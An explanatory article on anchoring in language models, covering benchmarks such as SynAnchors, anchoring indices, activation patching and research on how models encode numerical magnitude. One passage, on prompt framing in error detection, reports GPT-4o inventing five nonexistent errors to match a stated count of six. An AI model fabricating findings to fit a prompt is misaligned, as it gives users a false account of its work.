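# How language models represent numbers, and whether this explains anchoring in their estimates

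## What is anchoring, and how does a language model read a number?

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number that came before it. In the classic demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10, and 45 in the group that saw a 65.

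An *anchor* is a number that someone sees before making an estimate, and that may shift the estimate towards it. This shift is the *anchoring effect*. Researchers measure it by comparing the estimates of people who saw the anchor with those of people who saw no anchor or a different one. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) lists courtroom sentencing, negotiation and property pricing among the settings where researchers have found the effect. The best-known explanation, insufficient adjustment, is that people start from the anchor, move towards a plausible answer and stop too early.

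Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, appear to show a similar effect. When a prompt contains a high number, the model's estimate of an unrelated quantity often comes out higher. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), which measured how anchors move the probabilities that several models assign to candidate answers, warns against inferring a human-like mechanism from this similarity in outputs. Researchers can't replace a person's thoughts partway through an estimate, but they can replace a model's internal values if those are open to inspection. This lets them test what happens between the anchor and the answer.

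### Two procedures and one index

Tversky and Kahneman first asked people whether a quantity was higher or lower than X, then asked them to estimate it. This procedure is called *comparative anchoring*. X can be arbitrary, as the number on the wheel was, but the first question makes people compare it with the quantity they are about to estimate. *Incidental anchoring* omits that question. People see a number with no stated connection to what follows, then make an estimate.

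The difference matters because the comparison itself may cause much of the anchoring effect. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) points out that asking people to compare an anchor with the answer already makes them treat it as a possible answer. In the first study, students drew a slip of paper with either the number 1,930 or no number on it. Some of those who drew the number compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others compared it with the number of physicians in the local phone book. All the students then estimated the number of countries, and those who had drawn 1,930 gave higher estimates than those who had drawn no number. From five studies, the paper concludes that an uninformative number can be enough to anchor an estimate if people pay sufficient attention to it.

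Later evidence for incidental anchors in people is weaker. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* tested whether numbers in the surroundings affect what people expect to pay (for example, at a restaurant named Studio 97 rather than Studio 17). Three studies found no statistically significant effect, while comparative anchors had a robust one. This conflicts less with the phone book finding than it seems to, because those students still had to do something with their 1,930.

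Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, ran both procedures on language models. In the comparative procedure, they asked, for example, whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500. The model had to answer in one word, and then they asked it for the number. In the incidental procedure, they put an unrelated sentence about a slot machine or the number of socks in a drawer before the question.

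To put a size on comparative anchoring, researchers often use the *anchoring index*, which Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed in 1995. It divides the gap between two groups' median estimates by the gap between their anchors:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

One of their questions was about the length of the Mississippi. The median estimate was 300 miles with an anchor of 70 miles, and 1,500 miles with an anchor of 2,000. The index is the 1,200-mile difference between the medians divided by the 1,930-mile difference between the anchors, or about 0.62. An index of 0 would mean that the choice of anchor made no difference, and 1 would mean that the median estimates were as far apart as the anchors. A separate group that saw no anchor gave a median of 800 miles, so the low anchor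 pulled the median down by 500 miles and the high one pulled it up by 700, which together make up the 1,200 miles in the index.

Jacowitz and Kahneman's mean index over all their questions was 0.49. Yasseri and Reher got 0.61 from players of a forecasting game in which the anchors were mostly true and relevant hints, and they describe the players as having "adjusted" their predictions to about 60 percent of the anchor. We can't infer adjustment from the index, because it is a ratio of two gaps and would be the same whether people adjusted from the anchor, averaged it with their own guess or did something else.

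The anchoring index also depends on how far apart the experimenter sets the anchors. Yasseri and Reher found that the shift in estimates grows with the distance between anchors and then levels off, so very extreme anchors should produce a lower index. Jacowitz and Kahneman took their anchors from the 15th and 85th percentiles of unanchored estimates, while Huang and colleagues set theirs between half and twice the true value. Huang and colleagues also take the absolute value of the index, because on a few questions some models gave higher estimates after the lower anchor. Taking the absolute value counts these reversals as anchoring. Random variation in the medians also produces a positive score, so an average over many questions will be above zero even for a model that anchors do not affect. Their comparison with a human range of 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore rough.

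### One prompt, from tokens to answer

One of Huang and colleagues' incidental prompts reads, "The slot machine stopped on 114. What is the weight of a pelican (kg)?" No flying bird weighs anywhere near 114 kg, so a sensible reader would ignore the number. Nearly all current language models share the same basic design, the transformer, and they process the number in much the same steps.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, the units that a model reads and writes. Common words usually stay whole, while rare ones are split into several tokens. The number 114 may be one token or three, depending on the tokenizer. Each token is an entry in a fixed list, and nothing in the list marks "114" as larger than "113". If the model treats 114 as a quantity, it learned to do so in training.

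The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a model used in several anchoring experiments). This vector is the starting state of the *residual stream* at that token's position. The residual stream works like a running total, and each layer adds its output to it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with an attention component and an MLP.

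Attention moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Each layer has many *attention heads* that do this. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* separates two operations in a head. One sets how much each earlier position counts, and the other sets what a position contributes once the head attends to it. A head at the end of the pelican prompt might draw heavily on "pelican" and a little on "114", then add the mixture to the residual stream at that position.

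For a transformer, the comparative and incidental procedures differ in more than wording. Attention in these models can only use text up to the current position. When the model processes "114", the pelican has not been mentioned, so the vector at that position cannot contain anything about pelicans, however many layers it passes through. The model can only combine the slot machine and the pelican later in the prompt. In the fjord example, the 2,500 comes after the question, so its vector can include something about fjords. The model's own "higher" or "lower" is also in the text by the time it has to give an estimate.

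The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is the part of a layer that transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. In *Some intuitions about transformers*, Arora (2022) says that MLPs do about 80 percent of the computation in OPT-175B, a large model of that time, and stresses that they do not move information between positions. An MLP at the end of the prompt can therefore combine "weight", "pelican" and "114" only if attention heads have already brought some information about each to that position.

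After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If the slot-machine sentence raises the logit of "12" by 0.7 relative to that of "8", the odds of "12" against "8" roughly double.

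The system now picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, an answer of 12 takes two steps. After the first step, the answer so far is "1" and could still become 1.5, 12 or 114, so no single step has to determine the estimate. The choice of token is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and Huang and colleagues asked a model each question 100 times with the anchor sentence and 100 times without it.

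Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, avoided answers that span several tokens by making the task multiple choice. The prompt lists nine candidate numbers under the letters A to I, and the model replies with a letter, so the whole answer can be read from the logits of nine single tokens. This makes the computation much easier to study, but it also changes the task from writing a number to choosing a letter, which Owusu and colleagues acknowledge limits what their results cover.

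### Present or used

Researchers have two main ways of looking for the 114 along this path, and the two support different conclusions.

A *probe* is a simple predictor, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal vectors. To look for the anchor, they would run many versions of the pelican prompt with different slot-machine numbers and collect the vector at, say, the final position after layer 15. They would fit the probe on some of the prompts and test it on the rest. If it recovers the slot-machine number on the test prompts, information about the anchor is *present* at that point in the model. That information may still have no influence on the answer, because the residual stream holds plenty that never affects the next token, and a probe can detect that too.

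*Activation patching* tests whether the model *uses* the information. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In the pelican case, one prompt could contain the 114 and the other a meaningless string of the same length. The experimenter would then copy the vector at one position and layer from the run with the 114 into the run without it. If the estimate goes up, that vector carried some of the anchor's influence. A null result is harder to interpret, because the influence may travel by several routes and one patch covers only one of them.

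The details of the swap decide what a result means. Huang and colleagues use three runs. The clean run processes the prompt as it stands. The corrupted run adds noise to the input vectors of chosen tokens, including the anchor and the subject of the question. The restored run repeats the corrupted one with a single clean value put back. They then score that value by

D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored),

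where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the distributions are those over the next token. A high score means that putting the value back repairs much of the damage, so the value matters for the answer. The score does not reveal which way the value pushes. A vector that draws the estimate towards 114 and a vector that holds it near a realistic weight could score equally well.

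Owusu and colleagues use a measure that shows the direction of an anchor's effect. They compare a prompt that contains the anchor with a control that replaces the number with a string of X's of the same token length. For each prompt, they take the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matches the anchor. This difference is lower than in the control when the anchor shifts the model away from the correct option and toward the matching one.

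Patching can show that a vector affects the answer, but not which information in the vector is responsible. A vector of 4,096 numbers can hold the anchor's size, its digits and the fact that some number occurred. Even if a probe finds the anchor's size in a vector and a patch shows that the vector affects the answer, something other than the size may be responsible. To find out, an experimenter would have to change only the component that the probe reads and see whether the answer changes with it.

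### Three candidate explanations

On the *shifted representation* account, the model forms an internal estimate of the pelican's weight as a quantity, and the anchor of 114 raises that estimate. The model's answer then expresses the distorted estimate accurately enough.

On the *transport* account, attention heads copy the anchor's tokens, or something close to them, to the position where the answer begins. This raises the logits there for 114 and numbers that resemble it. The model's internal estimate of the weight, if it has one, need not change.

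According to the *co-occurrence* account, the model has learned from its training text which numbers tend to appear together, so a large number in the prompt makes the model more likely to produce other large numbers. *CBEval* (2024), a framework for testing models for cognitive biases, suggests something similar, that several high values in a prompt may lead a model to keep producing high ones.

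All three can be true together, partly because they describe different things. Co-occurrence is about what the model learned in training, while a shifted representation and transport are about what the trained model does with a particular prompt. A model could learn from text that numbers in the same passage tend to be of similar size. It could then use this pattern through attention heads that carry a trace of the 114 to the end of the prompt, where an MLP uses it to raise the estimate of the pelican's weight.

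## How far do irrelevant numbers move models' estimates?

A shifted representation, transported tokens and learned co-occurrence would all move an estimate towards the anchor, so finding anchoring doesn't show which is responsible. How far the estimate moves, on which questions and after which anchors might help distinguish them. In early experiments, Lou and Sun found anchoring in GPT-4 and Gemini that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor fully removed, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026). Those models are now old, and results for newer ones range from no measurable shift to an almost exact copy of the anchor.

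### The SynAnchors benchmark

The questions about fjords and pelicans come from SynAnchors, a benchmark of 60 comparative and 40 incidental questions. Huang and colleagues wrote a few seed questions and had the model DeepSeek-R1 generate more in the same style. Human annotators then filtered these and looked up the true values. The team tested 11 models on both sets.

A comparative question counted as anchored if it passed two tests. The answers after the high and low anchors had to differ significantly (p < 0.05), and the anchoring index had to exceed 0.4. For incidental questions, Huang and colleagues replaced the index with a relative error:

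relative error = average of |answer with anchor − answer without| ÷ answer without

An incidental question counted as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the relative error was above 0.2.

| Model | All questions anchored | Comparative questions anchored | Incidental questions anchored | Average index (comparative) | Average relative error (incidental) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
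| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.5% | 50.0% | 61.1% | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.1% | 47.7% | 67.5% | 0.618 | 0.623 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.1% | 63.0% | 34.2% | 0.606 | 0.230 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 46.3% | 58.6% | 36.8% | 0.590 | 0.299 |
| Falcon3-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 45.0% | 0.389 | 0.332 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% | 0.463 | 0.233 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% | 48.3% | 20.0% | 0.475 | 0.164 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7% | 38.3% | 29.0% | 0.394 | 0.270 |
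| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 36.7% | 12.8% | 0.340 | 0.114 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0% | 31.7% | 15.0% | 0.278 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 22.0% | 33.3% | 5.0% | 0.321 | 0.080 |

Overall, 22 to 61 percent of questions counted as anchored, depending on the model. The two models that write out their reasoning before answering, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest overall percentages. Eight of the 11 models anchored on a smaller share of incidental questions than of comparative ones.

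These percentages don't measure how often anchoring happens in ordinary use, because the annotators kept questions whose answers common models were unlikely to know, which makes an anchor more likely to affect the estimate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reused the comparative questions but excluded 24 of the 60. Nineteen had no factual answer, such as those about preferences or bargaining, and the other five had ambiguous units or doubtful true values.

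The 61 percent figure comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, which often failed to give a usable answer. Huang and colleagues dropped any question with too few usable answers, and the percentages imply that only about two of the 60 comparative questions remained for this model. Its total therefore reflects almost entirely the incidental questions, which have the weaker measure.

Relative error is a flawed measure of anchoring because it counts any movement, including random variation between samples. Suppose the slot machine has no effect on a model's estimates of a pelican's weight, which are 5 kg half the time and 10 kg the other half. If we pair these estimates at random, half of the pairs agree. A quarter go from 5 to 10, a relative error of 1, and a quarter go from 10 to 5, a relative error of 0.5. The average is 0.375, well above the threshold, even though there is no anchoring.

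The significance test gives some protection, since only about one question in 20 would pass it by chance alone. But if a model's answers scatter this widely, any small systematic shift that passes the test will count as anchoring, even a shift away from the anchor. That may be why the two smallest models score so badly on incidental questions. The comparative measure also ignores the direction of the shift, because it uses an absolute value.

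The two procedures are only loosely comparable because they use different thresholds, an index above 0.4 and a relative error above 0.2. A model could exceed one more easily than the other for reasons unrelated to the anchor's relevance. Still, the gap in the stronger models (36.7 against 12.8 percent for GPT-4o) is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference.

For most of the models in the table, the average index is close to the share of comparative questions that count as anchored. The figures are 0.340 and 36.7 percent for GPT-4o, and 0.606 and 63.0 percent for Mistral-7B. We would expect roughly this if the index were near 1 on some questions and near 0 on the others, but the averages alone can't distinguish that from a mixture of fairly strong and fairly weak shifts.

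### What the model already knows

A more direct test found this kind of split. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B two sets of comparative questions with the same structure. One set covered real, general-knowledge quantities, and the other covered invented commodities, about which the model could not have learned any facts. The median anchoring index was exactly 0.000 for the real quantities and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented commodities.

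In half of the conditions, Bose also told the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias. If the model were imitating the results of famous anchoring experiments it had read about, it should anchor more when told this. The index stayed at zero for real quantities and rose only slightly for invented ones, from 0.95 to 1.01 in the plain version of the prompt. So imitation is not a good explanation for this model's anchoring.

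The result on invented quantities may not be bias. If someone asks whether a fictional commodity costs more or less than 400, then asks for its price, 400 is the only information available, so an answer near 400 is reasonable. Bose gives this reading the same weight as bias. In 3 to 4 percent of cases, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher, so it did not always copy blindly. People, by contrast, also anchor when they know something about the quantity. Testing whether models do the same with partly known quantities would require questions that range gradually from well known to unknown, which Bose did not include.

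A model knows real quantities but not invented ones, and it is presumably also more confident about the real ones. Owusu and Feldman (2026) separated knowledge from confidence and found that a model is less susceptible to anchors when it is more confident, whether or not its answer is right.

The arithmetic of logits alone would produce such a pattern. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model's own and one nearer the anchor, and the anchor raises the logit of the nearer answer enough to double its odds. If the two answers were equally likely before, the model now gives the nearer one 67 percent of the time. If the model was 99 percent sure of its own answer, the nearer one rises only from 1 percent to about 2. The logit rises by the same amount in both cases, whether or not the model's own answer is correct. All three candidate explanations could produce such a rise, so although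 any explanation must fit the effect of confidence, that effect does little to distinguish between them.

The same arithmetic makes null results harder to interpret. In a pricing scenario, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* found an index of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5, while the other models gave exactly the same price every time, whatever the anchor. Those models may have ignored the anchor, or it may have moved some probability towards other prices without changing the price they gave. Experimenters can detect such a shift only by examining the probabilities, as *Anchors in the Machine* does for six open models. It found shifts that were mostly towards the anchor but varied greatly in size between models. It also used alternative questions and anchor pairs to make the result less dependent on items the models might have memorised.

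### The same number from a random or a reliable source

The effects of comparative and incidental anchors may differ partly because of how informative the number seems. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords might have a reason for choosing 2,500. Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues (2026) built AnchorBench, a benchmark that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Jhang's experiment keeps the numbers identical and changes only their purported source.

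It used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. In one version the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator and then asked whether the true value was higher or lower, much as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel. In the other version the same number came from a "reliable reference source". Jhang measured the effect with a logarithmic version of the anchoring index:

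log index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

If the true value is 900, the anchors are 1,350 and 600. Estimates of 1,000 after the high anchor and 800 after the low one would give an index of ln(1,000/800) ÷ ln(1,350/600), or about 0.28. On a logarithmic scale, halving and doubling are changes of equal size. The index keeps its sign, so shifts away from the anchor reduce the measured effect.

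When the prompt described the number as randomly generated and asked for a single answer, the estimates of OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved very little. So did those of gpt-oss-120B, which scored 0.039, close to Bose's zero for the same model on real facts. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.946, meaning its answers moved nearly the whole way to a number that the prompt had described as random and unrelated. With Bose's fictional commodities, moving toward the anchor was defensible because the anchor was the best information available. That defence doesn't apply here, unless the model failed to account for the description or treated the comparison question as a hint despite it.

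The small shifts in the newer models are better evidence of recall than of an ability to disregard irrelevant numbers. In a preliminary round, gpt-6.1-sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could already recall so many of the true values that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. A model that can recall the answer does not need an anchor, whether the anchor is described as random or reliable, so comparing the two descriptions is also less informative. The models did not respond to the descriptions in any uniform way, and Jhang points out that ignoring the "reliable" number is reasonable when it is wrong and the model can recall the true value.

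Jhang also asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of one, keeping the anchors and questions the same. Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, while gpt-oss-120B's rose from 0.039 to 0.197. An anchoring score therefore depends on the question format as well as the model, and a ranking of models by susceptibility may not hold under a different format.

### Does a larger number move the estimate further?

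Most of these experiments use one high and one low anchor, so they don't show what happens in between. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested a full range of anchors on Jev, a model that returns probabilities over a set of options instead of writing text. Each prompt described the same shoplifting case and opened by reporting the sum of two dice, from 2 to 12. Jev assigned probabilities to sentences between 3 and 9 months, and the experimenters took the weighted average. They collected 500 responses for each of the 11 sums.

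The dice sum had no bearing on the case, but it had a small, real effect on Jev's average sentence, which was 6.25 months after a sum of 3 and 6.55 months after a 9. In the human experiment that inspired the test, by Englich and colleagues in 2006, the same two sums produced averages of 5.28 and 7.81 months. If we put these means into the index formula in place of medians, Jev scores about 0.05 and the human participants about 0.42. The comparison is not quite fair, because the people tossed the dice themselves while Jev only read about them, and because Jev's options stopped at 9 months, which limited how far its average could move.

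The effect is also uneven. The average sentence fell as the dice sum went from 2 to 4, and generally rose only from 5 upwards. If Jev's estimate simply rose with the dice sum, a 4 should never produce a shorter sentence than a 2. Some other property of the low numbers must matter too, perhaps their position at or below the bottom of the scale, or the particular tokens "2", "3" and "4". Jev's confidence score, which reaches 0 when the probabilities are about as spread out as a uniform guess, never exceeded 18 percent, so even a weak influence could easily have affected its answers.

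Kapetanovic and colleagues found even less sensitivity to the anchor's size in a different task. They had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In the other, it also contained a note that the text was a revision, the attempt number, and a score from an earlier evaluation. The prompt presented this score as genuine, but the experimenters had drawn it at random from below 4.

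Seven of the eight models gave lower grades with the note. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude's drop cut its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. In selected cases, adding the note markedly changed the probabilities of individual score tokens, but varying the earlier score below 4 made comparatively little further difference. This pattern was clearest in GPT-4.1 and partly present in Llama-3.2-3B.

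The apparent anchoring effect is substantial when the comparison is a prompt with no earlier score, but much smaller when one earlier score replaces another. A model might grade more harshly after any failing score because it implies that somebody has already rejected the text. The note about the revision came with the score, so it may also contribute. All the earlier scores were below the threshold for acceptance, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would have raised the grades.

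The same team repeated the test on a commercial classification task in which the earlier evaluation was a category instead of a number. A wrong earlier label changed 10 percent of correct judgments to that label. Categories have no size or order, so an internal number line cannot explain this shift, and the result weakens the case for a purely numerical cause. Attention heads that copy earlier tokens could produce the shift, and so could a learned tendency to agree with previous evaluations.

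Susceptibility did not carry over between tasks either. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model whose grades showed no clear shift, with an average drop of 0.01, but in SynAnchors it counted as anchored on about a third of the questions.

### Counts, and the difference between high and low anchors

Numbers in a prompt affect estimates most when they are presented as facts about the task. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 passages, each with three to seven known errors. One prompt included an error count that was two too high, and another included one that was two too low. Between these prompts, the reported count moved by 3.3 to 3.7 errors in GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 82 to 94 percent of the four-error gap. It moved by about 0.2 and 0.1 errors in two Gemini models.

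The number here is hardly irrelevant, since "This text has exactly 6 errors—find them" is close to an instruction. Yang's design therefore can't separate anchoring from obedience or imitation, but it does show that a model may invent errors to reach a stated number. On one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found a single genuine error when given no count. When told there were six, it listed that same error and invented five more.

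The direction of a shift depends on whether the anchor is above or below the answer the model would otherwise have given. Without any stated count, GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many. Even the inflated number was far below that estimate, so it lowered the model's count. An experimenter who defines high and low anchors only by the true value can mistake an ordinary shift toward the anchor for a reversed one.

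Owusu and Feldman report that high anchors act more strongly than low ones. An experiment can easily produce this asymmetry by accident, because anchors at half and twice the true value are equally far from it in ratio, but the high one is twice as far in absolute terms. The Mississippi example has the same problem. The high anchor moved the median further than the low one did, but it also lay much further from the unanchored median. Relative to distance, the low anchor had the larger effect.

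Yang's figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 allow a cleaner comparison, because its unprompted count was almost correct on average, so the two anchors were about equally far from it. The model's count moved 99 percent of the way to the high anchor and 83 percent of the way to the low one. This difference may also have a mundane explanation, since a model can always invent errors to fill a list but must leave out errors it has found to reach a low count.

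### What a mechanism has to explain

- Shifts mostly go towards the anchor, measured from the model's own unanchored answer. Exceptions occur, such as the fall in Jev's sentences between dice sums of 2 and 4.
- The size of the shift does not grow steadily with the anchor. In the grading task, the presence of an earlier score mattered far more than its value.
- Numbers that seem to bear on the question generally have larger effects than incidental ones, but a statement that the number is random does not protect every model.
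- Anchors have little effect on confident answers, including confident wrong ones, and can almost completely determine an answer when the model has nothing else to go on.
- High anchors appear to act more strongly than low ones, though the choice of scale and the demands of the task can create the same impression.

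## Do models encode a number's size as a position on a line?

An anchor can shift a model's internal estimate only if the model represents quantities in a form that can shift. The simplest such form is a *magnitude code*, which represents a number's size as a position along a line. Inside a model, this line is a direction in vector space, from vectors typical of small numbers to those typical of large ones. Suppose a model places a pelican's weight at 8 on this line. On the shifted representation account, the anchor from the slot machine would move the weight from 8 towards 114.

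The positions could be evenly spaced, as on a ruler, or crowd together as the numbers grow. On a logarithmic line, equal ratios take up equal distances, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. Anchors at half and twice the true value would therefore be equally far from it inside the model if the spacing is logarithmic, but not if it is even.

### Even or logarithmic spacing

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2 and Mistral models 9,000 addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to read the numbers from the residual stream. The readings correlated closely with the true values at every layer, and more flexible probes did no better. However, fewer than half of the readings fell within 1 percent of the true number. The models may encode some of the missing precision in another way, since *Language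 Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) reports wave-like number patterns that matter when judging how accurately models encode numbers.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found that models pack larger numbers closer together than an evenly spaced line would. Their prompts contained several numbers, each followed by an equals sign and a copy of the number. They took the vector at the last equals sign, where the model was about to copy a new number, and found the direction along which these vectors varied most, without using the numbers' sizes. They measured the spacing by comparing the gaps between successive powers of ten. On an even line, each gap is 10 times the one before (900 between 100 and 1,000, against 90 between 10 and 100). On a logarithmic line the gaps are equal, so the ratio is 1, and a ratio below 1 means even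 more compression. The fitted ratio was 1.05 for Mistral-7B, 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 0.54 for Pythia-2.8B.

Both results can hold, as an example with the numbers 10, 20, 100 and 110 shows. On an even line, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 110. With base-2 logarithms, the four positions are about 3.32, 4.32, 6.64 and 6.78, so the first pair is 1 unit apart and the second only 0.14. A linear probe can still read these positions, and raising 2 to the power of each reading gives back the original number. An error of 0.1 in a reading changes the recovered number by about 7 percent, which is less than 1 for the number 10 but about 7 for the number 100.

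Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on the base-2 logarithm of each number in all their experiments, so "linearly" in their title means that a weighted sum can recover the value. It does not imply that the numbers are evenly spaced. Over a short range, a logarithmic line is also hard to tell apart from an evenly spaced one. For example, 105 lies 51 percent of the way from 100 to 110 on a logarithmic line, compared with 50 percent on an even one.

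Choosing the direction that best matches the numbers themselves can also hide the compression, because fitting to evenly spaced targets stretches the line towards even spacing. When AlQuabeh and colleagues chose the direction this way, the ratio for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.83 to 2.62.

Their results only partly fit a single number line. The unsupervised direction put numbers in nearly the right order in most models, but in Llama-3.1-8B the rank correlation with true size was only 0.41. Random strings of letters also fell roughly into order of length in Mistral-7B and Pythia-2.8B, with correlations of 0.89. Part of an apparent number line may therefore reflect the length of the text.

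### Comparing all the distances at once

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested the spacing without first choosing a line. Cacioli put 26 values from 1 to 1,000 into five short sentences, such as "The number 20 is a quantity", and recorded the vector at the number's last token. Cacioli then averaged each number's vectors over the five sentences and measured the distance between every pair of numbers, giving a matrix of 325 distances per layer.

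Cacioli then compared this matrix with the ones that even and logarithmic spacing predict. With even spacing, 100 and 200 would be ten times as far apart as 10 and 20, while with logarithmic spacing the two distances would be equal. Cacioli had chosen the second half of the network for the main test before collecting data. Logarithmic spacing fitted better at all 16 of these layers in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with both distance measures. In the layers where Llama's pattern was clearest, logarithmic spacing explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distances, against 14 to 32 percent for even spacing. It also fitted better at every layer in the main test for a Qwen model that Cacioli added later, though the fit was looser.

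Larger numbers also have more digits, but grouping by length can't explain most of the pattern. When Cacioli statistically separated the effects of size and length, the logarithm of a number's size accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variance and its digit count for 8 to 15 percent. This doesn't prove that the model computes a logarithm, because other smooth curves that flatten as numbers grow would produce similar distances.

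However, Cacioli's *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found that in six models the distance between neighbouring numbers jumps at 10 and at 100, where a digit is added. For numbers from 70 to 130, the best correlation between each model's distances and logarithmic distance alone ranged from 0.14 to 0.44. Adding a fixed extra distance between numbers on opposite sides of 100 raised the correlation to between 0.32 and 0.68. A similar adjustment at 150, where no digit is added, made almost no difference.

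This matters for anchoring because an anchor is often within a factor of two of the true value. The smooth logarithmic trend dominates across three orders of magnitude, but when the estimate is 80 and the anchor is 120, the anchor's extra digit may matter more than the difference in size.

### One line or several

The shifted representation account also works only if the anchor and the estimate are on the same line, or at least on lines the model can relate. Cacioli's check on units gives some reason to doubt this, because vectors for equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than vectors for different quantities in the same unit. The slot machine's 114 has no unit and the pelican's weight is in kilograms, so we can't assume a model puts them on a common scale.

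The vectors for the same number can lie in different parts of the vector space depending on the task. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the vectors for 1 to 9 in sentences about counting, comparison, arithmetic and order. The relative distances between the numbers stayed much the same across these tasks. But in a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, the directions that captured most of the variation in one task usually captured less than 20 percent of the variation in another. A linear transformation could often map one arrangement onto another, so the model could in principle carry a number's size from one context to the next. Even so, a probe direction found in one kind of sentence may not match the number line in another.

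The results are least orderly for numbers in ordinary text. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, took passages from the web and labelled each number by its order of magnitude. In two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B, linear probes partly recovered the label, explaining 54 to 69 percent of the variance at the best layer. But the average vectors for the different orders of magnitude spread over four or five dimensions instead of forming a line, with no clear progression from small to large.

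Models can form a cleaner line for other quantities. Bassi and Tomar contrast their result with earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve, and that attention heads use this curve to compute how much room is left.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar drop in quality outside artificial prompts. Their best probe of Mistral-7B had a median error of 2.3 percent on a fixed question template and 19 percent on scientific papers. They suggest that numbers play many roles in real text, and that a model may represent them differently in each. If so, years, prices and page numbers may not lie on the same line. The vectors also contain more than size. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*,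 could reconstruct numbers accurately from models' embeddings, but the principal components explained less than 40 percent of the variation in the embeddings.

### Number-tuned neurons

A line through thousands of dimensions could come from many different patterns in individual neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for MLP neurons whose activity depends on a number's size. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, on the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40. For each model, they picked the neuron that best tracked size on some of the numbers and tested it on the rest. In every model, the correlation between that neuron's activity and size in this test was between 0.68 and 0.98.

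The response patterns researchers find in these neurons depend on how they select them. Ranking neurons by linear correlation with the number picks out only those whose activity steadily rises or falls as the number grows, because a neuron that responds most to 18 and less to both 5 and 35 gets a low score. Wu and colleagues used a method that also allows curves and found such bell-shaped neurons in every model. These made up as many as 43 percent of the 30 best-tuned neurons in Llama-3.1-70B, but were rare or absent among the top 30 in the Qwen models.

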